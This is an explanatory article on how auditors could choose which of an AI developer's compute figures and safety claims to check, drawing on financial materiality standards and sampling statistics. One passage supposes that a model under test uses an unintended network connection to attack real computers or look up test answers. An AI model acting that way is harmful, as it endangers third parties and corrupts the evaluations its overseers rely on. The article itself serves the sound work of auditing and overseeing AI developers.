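# How auditors choose which AI compute and safety claims to check

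## What developers report and what it takes to check a claim

An AI audit is an examination by outsiders of what an AI developer says about its models and how it builds and protects them. Developers tell regulators how much computing went into a model, and they publish accounts of the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Readers can seldom confirm these statements, because the logs, the test results and often the model itself stay inside the company. An auditor with access can confirm some of them, but checking even one may take weeks, so the auditor has to choose which to check. Financial auditors, who have long faced the same problem, check the largest items, the items most likely to be wrong, or a random sample, and they often combine these methods. Nobody appears to have published an audit that drew a statistical sample of AI developers' claims, so most of the evidence on how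 well each method works comes from finance, tax and environmental inspection.

### A compute figure and a safety statement

A claim is one checkable statement by a developer. Some claims are numbers. Training compute, for example, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training a model, and lawmakers use it as a rough sign of how capable, and so how dangerous, the model may be. Suppose that a developer reports 8 × 10^25 operations for its newest model. (Both the developer and the figure are invented.)

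Other claims are conclusions. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its properties, its risks and the tests behind the company's judgement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop such models, gives an example of a safety claim that a reviewer might face: "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". Suppose the invented developer makes this claim in its system card. An auditor can compare the compute figure with records, but the biology claim rests on a series of tests and inferences, any of which may be weak.

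### Who receives the claims and who may check them

In the European Union, developers report training compute to the European Commission. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, and Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation, including training compute and test results, and to provide it on request. Under Article 91, the Commission may demand these documents and any further information it needs to judge compliance, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers who break the rules. The Act does not require a yearly outside audit of these models, so a wrong figure can stay on file until an official asks about it.

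California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Only a handful of models exceed it today, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. Its Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, applies this requirement to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model above that threshold and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding year. From 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*.

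The yardstick for this audit is largely the company's own published safety framework, so it may depend on the wording of that framework whether the auditor looks at the biology claim at all. Lawyers also differ on who will read the results. National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* has the full reports going to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, with redacted summaries for the public, while Hunton's wording suggests that the state, too, receives a redacted version. A ban on material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework starts earlier, on 1 January 2027. (An error is material if it is large or important enough to change a decision of someone who relies on the claim.)

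The hypothetical developer calculated its own compute figure of 8 × 10^25 operations, which puts it under the European rule but not the American ones. A company's own compute figure therefore helps determine whether an auditor ever checks its other claims.

Whether Illinois will find enough competent auditors is disputed. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected in committee that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, answered that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* (May 2026). TechNet's objection has substance, even though its members have an obvious interest in lighter rules. An accounting firm that knows how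 to run an audit may have nobody who can judge a test of biological knowledge.

The federal government has preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to work with an external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether its controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint a common auditor, and the companies have not agreed on a single testing method. They are to meet regularly to establish standards.

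The president described the arrangement as "self-policing". On 4 October he also announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal agencies due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In November Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, faulted the Accord for a loophole and asked who audits the auditors. She heads a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a stake in the answer.

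Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily promised to go further. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month. These promises have no compute or revenue threshold, and no statute requires them.

### Frontier AI auditing and its four assurance levels

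*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how thoroughly an auditor should check, which none of these laws and pledges settles. In a frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, outsiders get extensive but secure access to information that the developer keeps private. They use it to verify what the developer says about safety and security, and to judge whether its systems and practices meet the standards that apply to them. In the paper, verifying means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a training compute figure, and frontier AI means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The paper uses capability rather than compute or spending on the grounds that it bears more directly on risk, so its scope differs from that of the statutes.

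Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rank audits by how much the auditor has to assume. The costs below are their own estimates, which they call highly uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One system through its programming interface, some internal documents, written statements about training | Most of what the company says |
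| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training and testing logs, compute allocation records, staff across several functions | That the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, detailed compute accounts, any process or decision | That the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
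| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware, facilities at short notice | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

In January 2026, only AAL-1, the lowest level, existed in practice. Brundage and colleagues counted among its first examples a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

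Currently feasible audits can only partly confirm the compute figure that determines which American laws apply to a developer. Accounting for all of a company's computing is technically hard, and Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at the lower levels will have to take claims about compute use on trust. An AAL-2 auditor does see compute allocation records, but the level's stated blind spots include undisclosed training runs.

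Starting at AAL-2, auditors re-run a sample of the company's internal tests to check whether the company conducted them as it described, and read samples of its logs. Auditors miss problems outside these samples. For the highest levels, Brundage and colleagues add random sampling of logs as one safeguard against a company showing auditors only what it wants them to see. They do not specify a sample size or a rule for drawing the sample at any level, and they note that the field has not agreed on how much a system must change before auditors have to check it again.

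An auditor's correct conclusions about a flagship product may not hold for the whole company, because a developer runs many models at once, and some are internal tools with wider permissions than anything it sells. Auditors also tend to check whatever is easiest to read, which may not be where the risk is, so a method for choosing claims has to correct for that tendency.

Brundage and colleagues suggest embedding auditors with at least the access of an ordinary employee as one way to keep findings current. They point out that American regulators already do this at the most important banks and at nuclear power plants. How much the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can find out will depend on whether they get that access.

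### Following each claim to its evidence

To check the figure of 8 × 10^25 operations, an auditor needs the records of the training run, the logs showing which chips worked on it and for how long, and the hardware configuration. The auditor can then compare the compute the company declared with the compute it logged. This requires someone who understands large training clusters, as well as interviews with the engineers who ran the job where the records lack detail. If the logs are in good order, this check may be fairly quick. Ruling out an undeclared run on another cluster is harder, because the logs of the declared run wouldn't show it. The auditor would have to account for every large block of compute the company controls.

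Checking the biology claim requires different people, and the Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to confirm such a claim. In replication, assessors rerun the developer's tests, which requires a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. In a methodology review, they ask whether the tests measure the right thing, since a high score on questions about pathogens may reflect only general knowledge of microbiology. In a holistic review, they trace the argument from the test results to the conclusion and look for gaps. Each method can miss problems. A methodology review cannot catch mistakes made while running the tests, and a holistic review relies on documents that describe how the safeguards were designed, which may differ from how they operate.

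A thorough check of this one sentence in a system card would combine all three, and would require a biologist, a specialist in designing evaluations and someone experienced in safety arguments. They would also need a version of the model with few safeguards, because they can't measure a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer.

The Frontier Model Forum writes that few organisations can conduct rigorous and secure assessments. Brundage and colleagues describe a small group of private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, plus a handful of government bodies. Their findings also go out of date quickly, because a developer can change a model or its filters within days of an audit. Assessors therefore ration their time. The Forum says they seldom replicate a whole set of tests, and concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.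 This is already a way of selecting claims, but it relies on judgement and does not measure what the assessors missed.

### The basic terms of an audit

Suppose the invented developer made 40 claims last year, including the compute figure and the biology claim. The auditor selects from the full list of 40, which is called the population.

A misstatement is a difference between what the developer claimed and what is true, whether accidental or intentional. If the training run actually took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, the reported figure is 3 × 10^25 too low. This understatement hides the fact that the model has crossed the American threshold. The biology claim is misstated if the model does give meaningful help with a weapon, but that error has no natural unit, so an auditor cannot simply add it to the error in the compute figure. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at the two lower levels to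 catch some honest errors but to be much less likely to catch fraud.

An omission is something the developer should have reported but did not, such as a second training run that appears in no filing, or a biology test with a bad result that the company left out of the system card. Auditors cannot find omissions by selecting from the list of reported claims, because omissions are not on it. They have to use other evidence, such as hardware records or employee testimony.

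Sampling risk is the chance that the claims an auditor checks give a wrong picture of the full set. Suppose 4 of the 40 claims are false and the auditor has time to check 5, chosen at random. There is about a 57 per cent chance that all 5 are true, in which case the auditor would find no errors even though one claim in ten is false.

Non-sampling risk is the chance that the auditor checks a false claim and misses the error. The auditor may check the compute figure and accept a log from which someone has removed a week of training, or may check the biology claim by correctly repeating a test that measures the wrong skill. A larger sample does not reduce this risk. When the audit has a fixed number of weeks, checking more claims lowers sampling risk but can raise non-sampling risk, because the auditor has less time for each claim.

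## When an error in a claim is material

An auditor who can check only a few claims needs to know which errors would matter most. Financial auditors call such errors material. Their usual definition is in International Standard on Auditing 320 (ISA 320), *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). A misstatement is material if one could reasonably expect it, alone or together with other misstatements, to influence the economic decisions of people who rely on the accounts.

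Materiality therefore depends on who relies on the information and what they use it for. Under ISA 320, auditors consider the common needs of users as a group, and may assume that these users know something about business and read with reasonable care. The users of a company's accounts are mostly investors. The users of a public body's accounts are often legislators and regulators, whose decisions need not be economic. The claims of AI developers are closer to this second case. The European Commission uses a compute figure to decide which duties apply to a model, while an investor in the model's developer may have no interest in that figure.

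### Size, nature and accumulation

Auditors usually begin with size. They apply a percentage to a total, for example 5 per cent of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer or 1 per cent of revenue for a non-profit organisation. A manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of $20 million would have a materiality threshold of $1 million, so an error of $1.2 million would be material by size.

A much smaller error can be material by nature. Suppose the manufacturer paid $50,000 to a firm its finance director owns and left the payment out of its accounts. The sum is a twentieth of the threshold, but investors want to know about dealings with insiders whatever the amount. ISA 320 lists such dealings and directors' pay among the items for which auditors may need a lower threshold. It also warns auditors not to treat every error below the overall threshold as harmless.

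Small errors can also add up. Twelve errors of $100,000 would be material together, but an auditor looking only for errors above $1 million would ignore each of them. Auditors therefore plan their work around a lower figure, performance materiality, which leaves room for errors that they do not find or that the company does not correct. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, calls the chance that such errors together exceed materiality "aggregation risk" in *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025).

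The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), which explains a new standard for auditing sustainability reports, gives the example of a company that reports the waste from four sites. The auditor sets materiality at 5,000 units for the whole company and at 3,000 or 4,000 for each site, depending on the risk of error there. The auditor finds errors of 2,550, 1,977 and 1,052 units at three sites and none at the fourth. Each error is within its site's limit, but together they total 5,579 units, so the company's waste figure is materially wrong.

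Tolerable misstatement is the largest total error an auditor will accept in a population without calling it materially wrong. American auditors use the term for performance materiality applied to a sample, according to *Clarified auditing standards*, from the Colombian accountants' institute INCP. Auditors usually set it below materiality because a sample misses some errors. If the manufacturer's auditor sets it at $700,000 and the sample points to a total error of $800,000, the actual error may still be below the $1 million materiality threshold, but the margin is too small for the auditor to conclude that without more work.

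### The 30 per cent margin for training compute

Training compute is a number, so an auditor can measure an error in it. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission accepts that developers cannot always calculate it exactly, for example when they have to estimate it before training is complete. Developers may work from hardware use or from the design of the model, as long as they believe the result to be "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The Commission also expects them to document their method, assumptions and the uncertainty in the result. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

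Suppose a developer reports 8.4 × 10^24 operations for a model, but the true figure is 30 per cent higher, at about 1.09 × 10^25. That is above the European threshold of 10^25, so the duties for systemic risk would apply, and the developer would have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The developer could have estimated in good faith, within the 30 per cent margin set for precision, and still have wrongly placed the model below the threshold. An auditor therefore cannot use that margin as a measure of materiality.

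The same relative error would not change the classification of a model with a claimed figure of 5 × 10^25 operations. The true figure would lie between 3.5 × 10^25 and 6.5 × 10^25, well above the European threshold and well below the American one of 10^26. The error could still be as large as 1.5 × 10^25 operations, about six times the error in the smaller model's figure.

To work out in advance how large an error would have to be to change a classification, an auditor can divide the gap to the next threshold by the reported figure. The table shows the results for four invented figures. The Commission's margin applies only to the European rules, but the same arithmetic works for the American threshold.

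| Reported operations | Next threshold | Understatement needed to reach it, as a share of the reported figure | True figure if 30 per cent higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 43% | 9.1 × 10^24, below |
| 8.4 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 19% | 1.09 × 10^25, above |
| 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 100% | 6.5 × 10^25, below |
| 8 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 25% | 1.04 × 10^26, above |

The Commission's wording sets the permitted error at 30 per cent of the reported estimate. If a developer reports 7.5 × 10^24, the true figure can therefore be as high as 9.75 × 10^24, just below the European threshold of 10^25. If the margin were 30 per cent of the true figure, the true figure could be as high as 1.07 × 10^25. On the Commission's wording, a model reported as below the threshold can be above it, with an error still within the margin, only if the developer reported more than about 7.7 × 10^24. An auditor with little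 time could start with reported figures between that number and 10^25, and ask to see the uncertainties that the developer documented.

Auditors in other fields already take thresholds into account. The IAASB's guide lists the gap between a reported figure and a regulatory limit among the things to consider when setting materiality. It also describes a company that aims to use at least 50 per cent recycled material in its packaging and reports 51 per cent. An error of little more than one percentage point would mean the company had missed its goal, so the auditor might design checks to catch an error of that size.

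Small errors can also add up within a single compute figure. The Commission counts computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, including computing used to generate private synthetic data (training material that another model produces), even if the developer later discards some of that data. Suppose the developer that reported 8.4 × 10^24 operations left out 6 × 10^23 for generating discarded data, 5 × 10^23 for fine-tuning and 6 × 10^23 for a late extension of training. Each omission is less than 8 per cent of the reported figure, but together they bring the total to 1.01 × 10^25.

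The size of an error still matters to some users. Someone adding up the compute used for all new models, to see how fast the industry is growing, would be misled far more by the error at 5 × 10^25. A regulator classifying models would care more about the one at 8.4 × 10^24. An auditor has to consider both the size of the error and the figure's distance from a threshold, and weigh them according to who will use the figure.

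### How auditors treat statements without numbers

A safety claim such as the one about biological weapons has no total from which to take 5 per cent. For work on subjects other than past accounts, auditors have a general standard, ISAE 3000 (Revised), which the IAASB published in *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013). The standard applies to a broad range of subjects, according to *Assurance opinions on ESG metrics under ISAE 3000 (Revised)* by ICAEW, an English accountants' body, so a firm could use it to examine a developer's safety claims. Under the standard, the auditor judges what would influence users, whether or not the statement contains a number.

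The IAASB has a more specific method for sustainability reports, which also mix figures with descriptions of policies and safeguards. *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) sets out this method. It replaces ISAE 3000 for sustainability information covering periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). It does not cover AI safety claims as such, but auditors of those claims face much the same problem.

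Under ISSA 5000, auditors "determine" materiality for quantitative disclosures by setting a numerical threshold. For qualitative disclosures they "consider" it, which means they think through what could make the statement materially wrong and record the factors they took into account. The IAASB's guide explains that it is impracticable to set a threshold for qualitative disclosures, or a single threshold for a whole report. The IAASB (2026) released further answers on materiality in June 2026, which keep the same division, according to the accounting firm BDO's *New IAASB guidance clarifies the application of materiality under ISSA 5000*.

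Several of the guide's examples carry over to AI. Users may tolerate less error in information about food safety than about the recycling of harmless waste, because the consequences of poor food safety are worse. At a mine, even one death in a year would probably be material, so a percentage threshold makes little sense. In another example, regulators would investigate a site only after ten safety incidents, but local people said two would affect their decisions, including whether to work there. The auditor sets materiality at two, because a higher threshold could miss an error that matters to the community. An auditor of an AI safety claim would also have to consider people whom a dangerous model could harm, as well as customers and investors.

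Materiality does not depend on how thorough the audit is. ISSA 5000 applies the same materiality to a light examination (limited assurance) as to a fuller one (reasonable assurance), because users need the same information in both cases. By the same reasoning, a false biology claim matters as much at AAL-1, the lowest level Brundage and colleagues propose, as at AAL-2, although an AAL-1 auditor is less likely to find it.

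### A weight for each claim

An auditor following ISSA 5000 would write down why a safety claim is important without giving it a number. But an auditor who has 40 claims and time to check only 5 has to rank them, and needs a numerical weight for each to select claims at random in proportion to their importance. The scheme below shows one way to assign these weights. No standard prescribes it, and the scores are invented.

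The auditor scores each claim 1, 2 or 4 on three questions:

- **What decision rests on the claim?** A claim scores 1 if nobody is known to use it for a decision, 2 if it is one piece of evidence among several, and 4 if it settles a decision, such as whether to release a model.
- **How severe is the harm if the claim is false?** Minor losses score 1, serious harm that people can contain or repair scores 2, and many deaths or irreversible harm score 4.
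- **Would another safeguard catch the failure?** The score is 1 if an independently tested safeguard would, 2 if there is a safeguard that no outsider has tested, and 4 if there is none.

The weight is the product of the three scores, so it ranges from 1 to 64. Multiplying makes sense because harm requires all three conditions: someone acts on the false claim, the consequences are bad, and nothing else prevents them. If the auditor added the scores instead, a claim about a severe danger would get a high weight even if no decision depended on it. The weight doesn't include how likely the claim is to be wrong, which is a separate reason for checking it.

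Compute figures can be scored the same way, with the first score, for the decision, depending on how far the figure is from a threshold. A figure of 8.4 × 10^24 scores 4 because it determines whether the European duties for systemic risk apply. A figure of 5 × 10^25 scores 1 if it is needed only for classification. The table gives weights for six claims by invented developers.

| Claim | Decision | Severity | Other safeguard | Weight |
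|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons | 4 | 4 | 2 | 32 |
| The test environment was isolated from the internet | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Training took 8.4 × 10^24 operations | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| The model refused 98 per cent of harmful requests | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Training took 5 × 10^25 operations | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The model scored 71 per cent on a public mathematics test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

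### Hard cases

Suppose that the mathematics score should have been 64 per cent. An error of seven percentage points is large, but it changes no decision if nobody relies on the score, and anyone can repeat a public test. A weight of 1 seems right as long as nobody relies on the score. If the company has a rule that models below 70 per cent on this test may skip a fuller safety evaluation, the score determines whether a model may skip it, and the weight rises. Customers may also start to rely on the score if the company puts it at the top of its launch announcement, and the IAASB's guide lists prominence in a report among the factors that affect materiality.

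Even an immaterial error can be a sign of a wider problem. ISSA 5000 requires auditors who find a misstatement to consider whether it means that the company's controls are failing. If the same faulty program scored the mathematics test and the biology tests, an auditor who dismissed the error in the mathematics score as immaterial would miss a reason to doubt the biology scores.

The isolation claim is more serious, even if it is false only because an engineer left one network connection open. An error this small may still be material, just as a single death at a mine may be. A model being tested for hacking skills could use the connection to attack real computers, because isolation was the only safeguard. The open connection also casts doubt on the test results, because the model might have looked up answers. An auditor who considered only how the claim affected the decision to start the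 test would miss its importance for every later decision that relied on the results.

ISA 320 offers little help in finding errors that are material solely because of their nature. In the 2010 text, the IAASB considered it impracticable to design checks for them. The FRC's updated version says that it is impracticable to design checks for *all* such errors, and adds that auditors should consider the nature of possible misstatements in disclosures when they design their checks. An auditor of a developer could do this by listing, before the work begins, the safety claims that a single exception would make false. The list would include the claim of isolation and a claim that no unauthorised person has had access to the model.

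The refusal claim may be accurate and still mislead. Suppose the model did refuse 98 per cent of harmful requests, but the company counted only single requests in English. In longer conversations the model refused just 60 per cent, and the summary mentions neither fact. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) counts both omitted information and information that obscures or misleads as misstatements. The claim to check is therefore what a reasonable reader would take from the sentence, which is that the model refuses nearly all harmful requests. An auditor who confirms only the 98 per cent figure has selected the right claim but missed the error. Giving the claim a high weight makes it more likely that someone will check the summary, but does not ensure that they will ask for the results the company left out.

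Small errors can also accumulate in the biology claim, but in a different way. The company may have used slightly weak prompts, scored a few doubtful answers in its own favour and tested a version a week older than the one it released. None of these flaws alone overturns the conclusion, and the auditor cannot add them up like errors in waste figures. The auditor can instead ask whether the conclusion would still hold if all of them were corrected at once.

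### Can a company steer the weights?

The weights are arguably arbitrary. No fact makes a claim that settles a decision exactly twice as important as one that only informs it, and two competent auditors could disagree about how severe an escaped model would be. The IAASB had reasons for not asking auditors to put numbers on qualitative statements, and multiplying three judgements can produce a score that looks more exact than any of them.

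A company that wants to avoid scrutiny can also influence the scores in several ways. It can describe its filters as tested and reliable, which lowers the weight of the biology claim. It can split a claim that settles a release decision into several statements, none of which settles it alone. It can also suggest which users the auditor should consider. The IAASB's guide tells auditors of sustainability reports to ask whether a company has chosen only stakeholders interested in the indicators that make it look good.

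An auditor can test how much the choice of scale matters by recalculating the weights with other scores. In the table above, the biology claim has 32 per cent of the total weight. If the scores are 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 4, its share is 28 per cent, and if they are 1, 3 and 9, it is 37 per cent. The order of the six claims stays the same. The share of the mathematics score falls tenfold, from about 1.5 per cent on the flattest scale to 0.15 per cent on the steepest. The choice of scale therefore makes little difference to the claims at the top but greatly changes the chance that an auditor will ever check those at the bottom.

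Steering is a more serious problem than splitting claims. If the company persuades the auditor that its filters have passed an independent test, the biology claim's last score falls from 2 to 1 and its share drops from 32 to 19 per cent, a bigger change than either alternative scale produced. The auditor should therefore see the independent test before lowering the score. Splitting is easier to counter because ISSA 5000 lets auditors group disclosures differently from the company, so an auditor can recombine the parts of a release argument and weigh them as one claim.

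Publishing the scoring rules before the developers make their claims would help with both problems. Outsiders could criticise the scale, every developer would face the same one, and a company could not argue for a new rule after learning which of its claims scored highest. ISSA 5000 already requires auditors to document the factors behind their materiality judgements, but in files the public cannot read. It also requires them to revise materiality when they learn something that would have changed their initial judgement. With published rules, an auditor could make such a revision openly, giving the old weight, the new one and the reason.

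If an auditor publishes its scoring rules, a developer can work out which claims will score low and be careless with those. ISSA 5000 similarly warns auditors that discussing detailed procedures with a company can make the checks too predictable. An auditor can reduce this risk by publishing the rules but not the list of claims to be checked, and by choosing some claims at random so that even a low-scoring one might be checked.

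## Sampling claims in proportion to their weight

Financial auditors have a standard method, monetary unit sampling, that favours large items while leaving every item some chance of selection. The auditor treats an account as a long line of single dollars, picks dollars at regular intervals, and checks the invoice or loan each one belongs to. Every dollar has the same chance of being picked, so the auditor is four times as likely to check a $1,000 invoice as a $250 one. Statisticians call the general method probability-proportional-to-size sampling. Lakis and Masiulevičius (2017), in *Limitations and Application Possibilities of the Monetory Unit Audit Sampling Method*, describe monetary unit sampling as the most widely used form of statistical sampling in auditing. Many auditors use no statistical method, however. In a 2007 survey that the paper cites, only 5.3 per cent of Lithuanian auditors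 used one.

An item's size can be measured in something other than money. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes audits that choose batches of ballots in proportion to the largest error each batch could contain. An auditor of AI developers could similarly use materiality-weighted sampling, in which a claim's chance of selection is proportional to its weight in a scoring scheme.

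### Drawing a sample from 20 reports

In an invented example, 20 developers each file one report containing several claims about safety and compute. The auditor adds up the weights of the claims in each report and scales the sums so that they total 1,000. Three large reports weigh 200 each, five medium ones 50 each and twelve small ones 12.5 each. The auditor will tolerate false claims with a total weight of up to 300, and wants to be 95 per cent confident that the actual total is no higher.

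1. **List the reports.** GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, has its auditors test whether a list is complete before they sample from it.
2. **Cumulate the weights.** The first large report runs from 0 to 200, the next from 200 to 400, and so on to 1,000.
3. **Set the interval.** Dividing the tolerable misstatement of 300 by 3 gives an interval of 100, and so ten selections.
4. **Take a random start.** The auditor draws a number between 0 and 100, say 30.
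5. **Select.** The auditor takes the reports that contain the points 30, 130, 230 and so on up to 930.
6. **Check.** The auditor follows every claim in these reports to its evidence.

| Reports | Place on the line | Selection points | Reports to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large 1–3 | 0–600 | 30, 130, 230, 330, 430, 530 | All three |
| Medium 1–5 | 600–850 | 630, 730, 830 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Small 1–12 | 850–1,000 | 930 | 7 |

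The ten selection points fall in only seven reports, because each large report is twice as long as the interval and so contains two points. The auditor still checks a large report only once. Large reports are always selected, whatever the random start. A medium report has a selection probability of 50/100, or 0.5, and a small one has a probability of 12.5/100, or 0.125.

The order of the list can affect the result. In this list, medium reports 1 and 2 can never both be selected, because no two points 100 apart fall within them. Lakis and Masiulevičius advise auditors who select at regular intervals to check that the list does not follow a pattern. Shuffling the list before the draw is the simplest precaution.

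A developer may also fail to produce the records for a report the auditor has selected. GAO tells its auditors to count an item as misstated if they can't find a suitable way to check it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which covers audits of spending from EU regional and social funds, lets auditors replace or exclude such items in exceptional cases. GAO's rule seems safer for AI claims, because a developer that could escape a check by losing a log would have a reason to lose it.

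### How many selections are enough

The divisor of 3 comes from the chance of finding at least one error. Suppose that false claims hold a share p of the total weight. A selection at a random point on the line misses them with probability 1 − p, and n independent selections all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of hitting at least one false claim is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For 95 per cent confidence, an auditor who expects no errors sets (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, where p is the tolerable share of error and n is the sample size, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. A tolerable misstatement of 300 out of 1,000 is a share of 0.3 and requires 10 selections, while one of 100 requires 30.

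The exact formula gives 9 and 29, so the rule is slightly cautious. The function in PracTools' *Sample sizes for a Monetary Unit Sample in an audit* is more exact still because it uses the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for auditors not drawing the same unit twice.

The same arithmetic fits an example in *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American listed companies. An auditor who finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the failure rate is probably no higher than 5 per cent, and 3 divided by 0.05 is 60. Two or more failures would rule out that conclusion.

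The factor of 3 changes with the risk the auditor is willing to take. AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a full guide to the method from the American accountants' institute, gives a factor of 2 for a 14 per cent risk of accepting a population that is materially wrong, and 1 for a 37 per cent risk. At a 1 per cent risk the factor is 4.61, according to Lakis and Masiulevičius. With a tolerable misstatement of 300, the auditor of the 20 reports would therefore make 4 selections at a 37 per cent risk and 16 at a 1 per cent risk.

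Financial auditors accept a high risk that a sample will miss a material error when they have other evidence. The PCAOB illustrates this with a model that divides the overall risk of missing a material error by the risks that earlier safeguards would miss it. Suppose the overall risk is 5 per cent, the company's controls would miss half of all material errors, and comparisons with other data would miss 30 per cent. The auditor can then accept a sampling risk of 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.3), or 33 per cent. The European Commission similarly allows a confidence level as low as 60 per cent for a spending system that auditors have found highly reliable, but requires at least 90 per cent for an unreliable one. Auditors of AI developers have little basis yet for estimating how many errors a developer's controls would catch, so a factor of 3 is a sensible starting point.

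Reducing the tolerable misstatement from 300 to 100 triples the number of selections to 30, but many of them fall on the same large reports, so the auditor checks 12 or 13 reports instead of 7. The interval falls to 33.3, so the medium reports are also certain to be selected, and each small report has a 0.375 chance. At a tolerable misstatement of 37.5, the interval equals the weight of a small report, and the auditor has to check all 20 reports.

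A tolerable misstatement of 100 is probably better than one of 300. With a limit of 300, a large report with a weight of 200 could be entirely false without exceeding the limit. The PCAOB tells auditors to judge which items are too important to leave to sampling, such as those that could exceed the tolerable misstatement on their own. If a single false report from a leading developer would be material, the limit should be below 200.

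The formula also leaves out non-sampling risk, the chance of checking a false claim and missing the error. The PCAOB model treats this risk as negligible, on the grounds that good planning and supervision can make it so. That assumption is reasonable for an invoice but much less so for a claim about biological weapons. If a check catches only half of the false claims, the chance of finding an error with 30 selections and a false share of 0.1 falls from 96 per cent to 79 per cent. Even 79 per cent is too high, because it treats every selection as a separate check, while a large report selected six times is checked only once.

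### Projecting an error to the whole population

Suppose the auditor checks the seven reports and finds false claims only in medium report 3. Those claims carry 20 of the report's 50 points of weight, so 40 per cent of the report is wrong, a percentage auditors call the tainting. Each selection stands for one 100-point interval of the line, so the auditor assumes that 40 per cent of that interval is wrong too. The projected misstatement is 0.4 × 100, or 40 points, twice the error the auditor found.

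The auditor is certain to check every item at least as large as the sampling interval, so errors in those items need no projection. GAO gives an example with an interval of $300,000. A $50,000 error in a $500,000 item counts as $50,000. A $100 error in a $1,000 item is a tainting of 10 per cent, so it counts as 10 per cent of the interval, or $30,000. The smaller error is scaled up because the auditor is likely to have missed many others like it.

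The projection is only a best estimate, so the auditor also calculates an upper bound that the true misstatement is unlikely to exceed. The AICPA provides factors for this, which at a 5 per cent risk are 3.00 if the sample contains no errors, 4.75 if it contains one and 6.30 if it contains two. The factor for one error is 4.75 because, if samples contained 4.75 errors on average, only 5 per cent of them would contain one or none.

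With no errors, the upper bound for the 20 reports would be 3.00 × 100, or 300, which equals the tolerable misstatement. A first error that made a whole report false would add 1.75 intervals (4.75 − 3.00), or 175 points. The error in medium report 3 has a tainting of 40 per cent, so it adds 0.4 × 175, or 70 points. This raises the upper bound to 370, so the auditor cannot conclude that the misstatement is within 300, even though the best estimate is 40.

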